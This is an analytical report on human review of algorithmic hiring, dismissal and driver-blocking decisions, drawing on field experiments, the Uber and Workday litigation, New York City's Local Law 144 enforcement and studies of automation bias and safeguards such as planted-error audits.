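Employers can also have AI gather evidence without recommending anyone. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this in a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment covered 48 job postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Applicants who passed an initial screen had a spoken interview with either a human recruiter or the company's AI agent. In both cases, human recruiters then evaluated the interview and the applicant's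 standardised test score before deciding whether to offer the job.

Zhao and Wei report that 67,056 of the 70,884 applications entered the experiment. The main comparison excludes those who could choose their interviewer, leaving 53,660 applicants. Those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The abstract of the 2025 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), adds that 18% more of them started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse.

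The last figure counts everyone who applied, so it rises when more people are hired and does not show that people interviewed by AI were more likely to stay once hired. If 18% more people start and 17% more remain a month later, about the same proportion of starters stayed in both groups. That is still a good result for the employer, because recruiters who make more offers would normally have to accept weaker applicants. The 2026 version also finds no fall in productivity.

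Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to consistency. The AI followed a more regular structure in its interviews but still responded to what applicants said, and its interviews produced more information useful for hiring. When many recruiters conduct interviews, some of the apparent differences between applicants come from who interviewed them.

The recruiters still made a real decision in this experiment, because the AI gave them no recommendation to approve. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. The AI also influenced the outcome by choosing what to ask, and a recruiter reviewing the interview afterwards cannot ask a question the AI missed.

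In this experiment the AI collected the information and recruiters combined it, which is almost the reverse of what the research on formulas suggests. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it into a decision. The experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, so it doesn't show whether a formula that combined the interview and test scores would have chosen better than the recruiters did.

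### Promotion and performance evaluation

There is less field evidence on promotion and performance ratings, and it is less direct. The advancement figures from Kuncel and colleagues, 0.42 for formulas and 0.36 for experts, come from five samples totaling 683 people. In two of the samples, the outcome was potential for advancement, not actual promotion. The gap between formulas and experts is also much narrower than for job performance. This may be because the same kinds of people predict who will advance and decide who does. An assessor who likes confident speakers will look accurate if senior managers like them too.

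On performance evaluation, Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, which found that managers' discretion can be valuable in a highly skilled service profession. The study examined discretion in general, not overruling software, but it supports the idea that managers judge better when they know the work and the person. Recruiters should rarely overrule a test of call-centre applicants, but it doesn't follow that a manager should rarely overrule a performance score for someone on her own team.

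A dismissal also keeps the company from getting the evidence needed to judge it. If a manager rejects an algorithm's dismissal flag, the company can see how the employee does over the following year, but if the manager confirms it, nobody finds out whether she would have improved.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Hiring records have the same gap, since they show how people performed only if somebody hired them. This can make a good test look useless. Suppose managers hire yellow applicants only when they are exceptionally impressive in person. Those few may do as well as the average green applicant, so the company may conclude that the ratings don't predict performance, even though most of the yellow applicants it rejected would have done worse. In the data from Hoffman and colleagues, among hires who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than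 reds. The differences among all applicants could well be larger.

Each study recovers some of the missing outcomes. Hoffman's team used applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. Cowgill's experiment gave interviews to applicants whom the screeners would have rejected. This is the most convincing method, but it provides no outcomes for applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners rejected. *A Brave New World of Hiring* describes a field experiment that followed applicants' later careers in the wider labour market. The AI's assessments predicted who would do well much better than human recruiters' did. Following everyone avoids missing outcomes, but success elsewhere depends on other employers, who may share the same prejudices.

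The outcomes employers record are often narrow. Length of stay matters in a job that most people leave within months, but someone may stay because she has no better offer, or leave because she is good enough to get one. Passing an interview is a useful measure only if the interviewers choose well. Thirty days is long enough to see whether a customer service worker turns up, but not whether she will handle difficult customers well in her second year.

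Employers and vendors also decide what researchers can see. The company that supplied Hoffman's team with data sells the test, and output figures were missing for most workers. One of the two researchers in the Jobindex study works for Jobindex, and PSG tested its own AI interviewer. The results may still be right, and some are unflattering to the companies. Jobindex, for example, let its employee publish evidence that its algorithm favours men. But companies are more likely to adopt a tool they expect to work, and an employer that found its tool rejecting good applicants would have little reason to invite researchers in.

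## Court cases, compliance checks and surveys of employers

Drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam for closing their accounts, and Uber said its staff had investigated every case first. An appeal court rejected this defence in 2023 because Uber could not show that the investigations were substantial. Employers seldom have to produce such evidence. Under New York City's law on hiring software, for example, employers largely judge for themselves whether their recruiters play a large enough role in decisions to exempt a tool from the rules.

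### Uber's fraud team

Uber told several drivers that it had closed their accounts because they had committed fraud, and they lost their income from the platform. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, nobody at Uber contacted them personally or heard their side first. The drivers, helped by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, argued that software had made the decision and asked for the information behind it.

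Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company said that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said the team could close an account only if two members agreed. As described, this procedure was more thorough than a manager confirming a dismissal flag within a minute. The district court accepted Uber's explanation in March 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful.

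The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had looked into each case manually. But the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a temporarily blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

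Both courts heard much the same description of the procedure. The district court accepted it as sufficient, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure made a difference. The appeal judgment establishes only that Uber had not shown that the team in Kraków did much, not that the team did nothing.

Uber's evidence might have been enough if it had shown that its team cleared, for example, 300 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged. That would show that a human could change the outcome and regularly did, though not that the team cleared the right 300. Careful reviewers might rarely overrule very accurate software, so a company using such software would need other records, such as notes of what the reviewer read and what the driver said.

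The court's interest in conversations with drivers goes a little further than the European guidance, WP251, which asks reviewers to consider all the relevant data but does not require them to speak to the person before deciding. That interest seems reasonable in a fraud case, because a driver may have an innocent reason for an odd route or a string of cancelled trips, and the reviewer is unlikely to find it in the trip data.

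### What the drivers were entitled to know

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Appeal limited this right to decisions covered by Article 22, which are solely automated and have significant effects. So if Uber had proved that its human reviews were real, this provision would not have required it to explain the algorithm, however much the reviewers relied on it.

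*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary in a Dutch law journal, criticises this reading. The GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases" covered by Article 22, which could mean that the right extends to other cases. Austria's data protection authority read it that way in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. That seems right to me as a matter of policy. An employee whose manager partly relied on a score has nearly as much reason to want an explanation as one whose manager never looked at her file, and she needs the explanation to find out which happened.

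Where the right applied, the court required companies to disclose the factors they considered and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. The court granted most of the drivers' requests across the three judgments it issued that day, but refused one driver's.

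The third judgment concerned Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In 2021 the district court had already ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal, WageIndicator reports, the drivers asked for information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated trips. A driver who gets fewer trips because of a score earns less. By largely granting the requests, the appeal court accepted that outputs with much smaller effects than dismissal can count as significant decisions. The same argument could apply to a performance score that determines who gets the best shifts or sales leads.

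The drivers did not get their explanation quickly, even after winning. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order about two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

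### The 2026 fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for closing drivers' accounts automatically. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, explains that Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and blocked drivers with low customer ratings either temporarily or permanently. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both types of decision.

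This finding is simpler than the appeal court's, because the regulator found no review at all, whereas the court had to decide whether a review by Uber's staff was real. The fine is therefore little help in working out how much a human has to do. It does suggest that companies can be wrong to focus on the final decision, since a temporary block also stops a driver's income, and a company whose staff carefully review final decisions may have nobody reviewing temporary blocks.

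PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the findings cover 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for them. Those drivers may have to wait longer for a final outcome, because Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a software vendor, instead of the employers that turned him down. He alleges that Workday's recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley is an African American man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he says he applied for more than 100 positions with companies that used Workday's screening tools and got no offers, the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights reports.

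Workday tells customers that its AI supplies information and that the hiring team decides what to do with it. If that is accurate, it is harder to see how Workday could have rejected anyone. Federal employment law mainly binds employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley, so his lawyers had to find another legal basis for suing it.

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* argued that Workday was an employment agency or, failing that, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The court dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, then filed a brief in support of holding the vendor liable, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory because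 nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates, but she allowed the agent theory. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's customers delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

The agent theory depends on what recruiters do. If an employer lets the software reject people, as in case 1, it has handed over part of its own function, so it makes sense to call the vendor its agent. If a recruiter reads every file and treats the recommendation as one opinion among several, Workday looks more like an adviser. The judge did not decide which description fits, because at this stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true.

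The surviving claims are about disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group even if nobody intended it. The court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, but Mobley's private suit has continued.

### The collective action and the weight of a recommendation

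On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley's age claim go forward on behalf of other rejected applicants aged 40 and over. This preliminary step allows him to notify them so that they can choose to join. Workday suggested that the group could number in the hundreds of millions. Judge Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination "is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026). Workday replied, fairly, that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence".

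Employers use the tools differently, and Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that some employers can switch features on or off. The judge still held that everyone in the group shared the central question of whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could answer it regardless of how much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

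That is a sensible way to decide whether people can sue together, but the weight recruiters give the recommendations could greatly affect the result. Suppose the software recommends 50% of applicants under 40 and 40% of older applicants, and recruiters treat the two age groups alike. If recruiters advance 30% of the people it recommends and nobody else, 15% of the younger applicants and 12% of the older ones advance, so the older group's rate is 80% of the younger group's. If recruiters also advance 10% of the people it does not recommend, the rates are 20% and 18%, and the ratio rises to 90%. If they ignore the recommendations, the difference disappears. Workday could therefore argue later that its customers' recruiters diluted any bias. Once both sides have exchanged evidence, it can also still try to show that the applicants' situations were too different for a collective case.

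In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people reproduced most of a simulated AI's racial bias, which suggests that such dilution may be small. But the participants were online workers choosing among equally qualified applicants. The records of Workday's customers would be much better evidence, because they could show how often real recruiters advanced applicants the software had marked down.

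In a later order the judge rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, HR Dive reports, and gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them. Workday then asked her to dismiss the revised claims. On 22 June 2026 she dismissed some of them but kept claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had adequately linked these claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there. Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, reports that the allegations cover applicants nationwide.

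After more than three years, the court has decided who may sue, under which laws and on what legal theory. In these rulings, it has not found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, or that the tools, rather than a recruiter, caused any of Mobley's rejections.

### New York City's definition

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* states that the city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

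The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so a clean result would not address most of Mobley's complaint. The audit also examines only the tool's output, so it will not detect any bias that recruiters add.

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That sounds broad, but the city's rules define the phrase narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count:

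1. the employer relies on the output alone;
2. it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
3. it uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

This makes the law easy to avoid, even for an employer acting in good faith. Suppose an employer gives a score 30% of the weight, the interview 25%, references 25% and experience 20%. The score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. If the employer combines the interview and references into one "recruiter assessment" worth 50%, the law no longer applies, although every candidate's total stays the same.

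Official weights can also misrepresent which criterion has the most influence. For example, an employer might count the score for 40% and the interview for 60%, both on a scale of 100. Scores vary a lot between candidates, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, with a standard deviation of 5. After weighting, the standard deviations are 8 points for the score and 3 for the interview. If the two are unrelated, the score accounts for about 88% of the variance in the totals, but the employer can truthfully say that the interview carries more weight.

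Of the four cases, the law clearly covers only the rejection of everyone below 60. The recruiter who opens only the top 20 files probably uses a covered tool too, since the ranking alone determines whose files she reads. But an employer might describe the ranking as a way to organise her work. The manager who interviews eight finalists can usually say that the law does not apply because the interviews mattered most. The law does not cover the dismissal in case 4, because it applies only to hiring and promotion.

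Colorado's rules require an employer that has seen a score to produce evidence that the score did not influence the decision, whereas an employer in New York can reach that conclusion privately. Consumer Reports' *New Research* makes the same criticism of New York's law, saying that companies essentially determine for themselves whether it covers them.

### Few audits and weak checks

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

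The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used any such tool, and others may have used one but decided that it did not substantially assist their recruiters. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from those that should have had an audit and did not. The researchers call this "null compliance", and it is a serious defect in a law intended to make hiring software more transparent.

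The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

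Those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review measured only how well companies complied when they accepted that the law applied to them. It could not identify employers that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, and these may well be the larger problem.

The department relied mainly on complaints but received few, partly because the city made complaining difficult. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain, because an employer that believes the law doesn't apply to it sends no notice.

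The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. These refusals weaken its defence, because low numbers of complaints are poor evidence of compliance when three out of four test calls are misdirected. Demonstrations may help if inspectors ask recruiters to work through a few real vacancies and watch which files they open.

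### What managers say about their tools

Court cases and audits concern employers that attracted attention. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is the best evidence on ordinary firms. The OECD sells no hiring software, so it has less reason than a vendor to want a flattering result. The survey covered over 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Interviewers telephoned mid-level managers between June and August 2024, according to a summary by Milanez and colleagues.

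"Algorithmic management" in the survey means software that fully or partly automates what managers used to do. In the United States, 90% of managers said that their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures do not measure the use of AI, because the tools need not use it and the definition includes software that allocates work schedules or records working time. Tools for evaluating workers were less common outside the United States, at 35% in Europe and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported a tool for sanctioning poor performance, the use closest to case 4, and 23% reported one for rewarding good performance.

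The OECD brief on the survey reports that 60% of managers thought the tools improved their decisions. They mentioned having more information, deciding faster and having more autonomy. The mention of autonomy is a little surprising, since the usual worry is that software takes decisions away from managers. A manager with better information may depend less on her own boss. Following a recommendation may also feel like deciding.

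Nearly two-thirds of managers using the tools had at least one concern, most often that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong (28%). Another concern, reported by 27%, was that they could not follow the logic of the tool's decisions or recommendations. These managers may struggle to meet a legal test such as California's, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output.

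None of this shows whether the decisions improved. The managers could be right, but people are poor judges of how much they rely on software. The French recruiters said they trusted a human expert more than an algorithm, yet they followed the algorithm's mistakes more often. Managers who miss a tool's errors will believe, and report, that it makes few.

Answers about safeguards have a similar weakness. Nearly 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, most commonly guidelines, but a firm can have guidelines that nobody reads. About 63% said that their firm consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that firms mainly consulted managers. TUAC has an interest in the matter, but surveying workers would be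 a better test than asking their managers.

Interviews can show more accurately how decisions are made if they cover each step as well as people's opinion of the tool. The ICO's conversations with British employers, for instance, revealed that some tools were making decisions that users thought the tools only supported. A survey question about whether a human makes the final decision would have missed this. A recruiter who reads every file and one who stops early would also both answer "yes".

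Even a detailed interview depends on memory and candour, and a recruiter may describe how she works on a quiet day rather than a typical one. Software logs, such as Jobindex's records of which candidates' details its recruiters opened, avoid this problem. An employer with similar records could show a court or an inspector how many of the 200 ranked files its recruiter opened, but not how carefully she read them.

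## Trials of safeguards against rubber-stamping

Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers judge a case themselves instead of simply approving the system's output. Some reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but mostly in flight simulators and online tasks. In the main hiring trial, none of the safeguards clearly improved people's choices.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

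One safeguard is to have the recruiter record her own decision before the system shows its recommendation. She then has to read the file, and a recommendation that differs from her decision gives her a reason to look again. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three safeguards against rubber-stamping with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and some only after a 30-second wait. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the suggestion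 and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. This drop seems to have offset most of the gain from correcting the AI's mistakes.

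The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. People also found the forcing versions more complex. When they had to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, only those who enjoy effortful thinking corrected significantly more of the AI's mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance.

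Recruiters might respond differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias in studies where experts did realistic tasks than in studies of online workers with no stake in the result. But expertise is not enough protection, because experienced recruiters also followed wrong advice in the French and German-language hiring experiments.

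*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a personnel selection study that varied when people saw an automated ranking. People who saw the ranking before reading about the candidates were less satisfied with their decisions, and less confident in their own ability, than people who read about the candidates first. This suggests that recruiters might accept the extra work of reading first, but it does not suggest that they would choose better people.

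Recording a person's first decision before showing the AI's recommendation also makes reliance on the tool measurable. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment, used this order to measure exactly how often people adopted a recommendation. The workers knew that the researchers could see how often they did so. A recruiter observed in the same way might stick to a bad first judgment for fear of looking dependent on software.

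### Making reviewers answer for the decision

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify what they did. Kupfer and colleagues report that in flight simulations published by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, being responsible for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. According to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so this does not show that an employer can get the same effect by telling staff they are accountable.

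Kupfer and colleagues ran the main hiring trial, with 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. One group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. This group did not check significantly more, or choose better, than participants given only basic instructions.

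Another group read a warning that similar systems make errors. For the first job, they opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 for the group with basic instructions. They chose an average of 4.4 of the five best applicants, compared with 4.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the second job, they chose 4.4, compared with 4.5. Yet the warned group rated their own decisions more highly, so a warning could make recruiters more confident without making them more accurate.

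The task was easy, which left little room for improvement. People who checked more tended to choose better, so a warning might help when the errors are harder to find. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. So an employer might do better to ask managers what they checked than to have them sign a statement accepting responsibility.

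### Explanations, uncertainty and hidden scores

In the hiring experiments by Cecil and colleagues, explanations did not significantly help people reject wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a recruiter can check "no forklift licence" against the file in seconds, but "moderate fit with the team" is hard to check even when the tool explains it fluently.

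Explanations may work better for other purposes, such as fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations improved fairness in an experiment on parole decisions. An employer could test similar explanations in hiring, but fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate. Zhao and Wei want hiring experiments to compare people working alone, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction linked to evidence in the file, and to measure decision time and correction rates.

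Showing the AI's uncertainty is meant to direct attention to doubtful cases, so it cannot help with mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. In the meal experiment, one group saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, but their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only an explanation.

Withholding the score altogether prevents it from influencing the reviewer, but also deprives her of good advice. In the field experiment by Avery and co-authors, showing evaluators the AI scores closed a gender gap in their ratings. Kupfer and colleagues tested a milder change, replacing the single matching score with separate ratings of education, abilities and personality. This change made no significant difference to how many of the best applicants people chose. Hiding the score only until the recruiter has decided keeps the advice available but takes more time.

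### Training

In her second flight experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. Those who learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.8 of its six wrong instructions. Those who learned that they must check followed 3.3. Those who also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

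The training on automation bias did not reduce how many events students missed when the aid gave no alert. Similar training might help a recruiter question a wrong rejection, but she could still overlook a false credential that the tool failed to flag.

Kupfer and colleagues cite other experiments in which people relied on a system less after seeing it fail during training. That could help or harm, because people who rely less on a good system may overturn more of its correct recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from West Point, the US military academy, had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks. The comparison adjusted for age, sex and several other differences, but it did not test the effect of training. In hiring, there was only weak evidence that taking an implicit association test first made people's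 choices less stereotyped.

Skills may also fade when people always have help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites an observational study of doctors who had started using AI in colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they did without AI, the rate at which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes may have contributed to the fall. American nuclear reactor operators have to stay in practice by working a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and they must pass an operating test every year. A recruiter could stay in practice by reading some files without AI scores, although none of these studies tested that in hiring.

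### A second reviewer

In Skitka's experiment, adding a second student did not reduce either kind of error, but the two students in each pair worked from the same display. Two managers who review a file separately might do better, depending on what happens when they disagree.

Suppose two managers each independently correct 40% of the system's mistakes and overturn 5% of its correct recommendations. If either can override the system, together they correct 64% of its mistakes but overturn 9.75% of its correct recommendations. If the system is 85% accurate, final accuracy falls from 86.75% with one reviewer to 86.3% with two. If both must agree to override, accuracy rises to 87.2%, even though they correct only 16% of the mistakes.

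For dismissals, letting either manager stop the decision may still be better. If 150 of 1,000 flags were wrong, this would prevent about 36 more wrongful dismissals than a single reviewer would, but about 40 more employees would be wrongly kept. The second reviewer is worth having if a wrongful dismissal is even moderately worse than wrongly keeping someone. The gain will be smaller if both managers tend to miss the same errors.

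### How many files a person can read

Reading 500 applications for one minute each takes eight hours and 20 minutes. At five minutes each, it takes 41 hours and 40 minutes, which is more than a working week. Reading only the 200 ranked applicants for five minutes each takes 16 hours and 40 minutes, and adding a second reviewer doubles that. An employer that gives one recruiter an afternoon has therefore ruled out careful review of every applicant, even if its policy requires it.

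*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells employers to give reviewers manageable caseloads and enough time. Time alone may not solve the problem, since students in the hiring experiments by Cecil and colleagues did no better with unlimited time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias. An employer needs to provide the time and then find out whether reviewers use it to check the AI's output.

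### Checking the people the system rejected

A recruiter who reads only the top 20 files can find applicants the system overrated, but not those it underrated. She could agree with all 20 recommendations even if dozens of the 260 applicants the system rejected were good.

Suppose she reads 40 of those 260 files, chosen at random, and finds four people who deserved an interview. That is 10% of the sample, which suggests about 26 such people among the 260, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 60 people (about 4% to 23%). Even if she found none, the true share could be as high as about 9%. The sample should be drawn from all 260 files, including those far below the pass mark, because a system that misreads a CV may give a good applicant a very low score.

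The recruiter should not know which files the system rejected, or she may glance at them and agree. Mixing them with high-scoring files and hiding the scores would make it harder for her to agree automatically. Reviewing the sample also does not make the other 220 rejections human decisions.

### What a 2% override rate can mean

Two employers can have the same override rate even if human review improves decisions at one and worsens them at the other. Suppose each reviews 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20, a rate of 2%. At the first, the system is 98% accurate and the reviewer corrects all 20 mistakes, so every final decision is correct. At the second, the system is 85% accurate and an inattentive reviewer overrides 20 cases more or less at random. She corrects three mistakes but reverses 17 correct recommendations, which lowers accuracy to 83.6%.

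The override rate is more informative if the employer has a separate estimate of the system's accuracy, *a*. If reviewers override a share *w* of the system's correct recommendations and a share *h* of its wrong ones, the overall override rate, *r*, equals *aw* + (1 − *a*)*h*. Since *aw* cannot be negative, *h* cannot exceed *r*/(1 − *a*). For example, if the system is 85% accurate and reviewers override 2% of its recommendations, they catch at most about 13% of its mistakes.

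Comparing reviewers can also help if the employer assigns files to them at random. If one reviewer overrides 2% of the AI's recommendations and another overrides 15%, they are using different standards, and someone should read a sample of their decisions to see which reviewer is better.

### Planting known errors

An employer can estimate *h* and *w* directly by giving reviewers cases whose right answer it already knows. The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, and Kupfer and colleagues propose planting errors and pointing them out to people who miss them. Gan and Gan recommend standard detection tests to reveal automation bias.

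1. Someone outside the recruiting team prepares invented applications with clear right answers, for instance because an applicant has or lacks a required licence.
2. The auditor attaches wrong recommendations to some and correct ones to the rest. The wrong ones include both mistaken rejections and mistaken recommendations to advance.
3. Recruiters review these files alongside real ones, with their usual workload and screen.
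4. The auditor counts how many wrong recommendations they corrected and how many correct ones they overturned.

If recruiters correct 28 of 40 planted errors, the estimate of *h* is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If they also overturn 8 of 160 correct recommendations, the estimate of *w* is 5%, with an interval of about 2.6% to 9.6%.

If the system is 85% accurate, the central estimates imply 91.25% accuracy after review. The unfavourable ends of both intervals give 85.1%, barely an improvement. If the system is 95% accurate, even the central estimates imply review lowers accuracy to 93.75%. The employer therefore also needs to estimate the system's accuracy. Forty planted errors may be too few to settle whether review helps, and roughly halving the width of the interval for *h* would take about 160 planted errors.

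These intervals also treat the cases as independent. If ten recruiters each receive four planted errors, the audit provides little evidence about any one of them, and large differences between recruiters make the overall estimate less certain than the interval indicates. The result applies only to the kinds of error the auditor planted. People who notice a missing licence may still overlook a bias that appears only across many vacancies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* assigns such problems to a separate layer of oversight, in which someone examines the system's aggregate results.

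Recruiters may recognise the test cases, for example because an invented applicant has no online profile or her CV looks too neat. They may also grow suspicious if one recommendation in five is wrong when they are used to one in 20. They would then check the test cases more carefully than real ones, and the audit would overstate *h*. Planting one error in every 50 files would be less conspicuous, but an audit with 40 errors would then need 2,000 files. Afterwards, the auditor can ask recruiters to guess which files were planted. If they do much better than chance, the estimates are unreliable.

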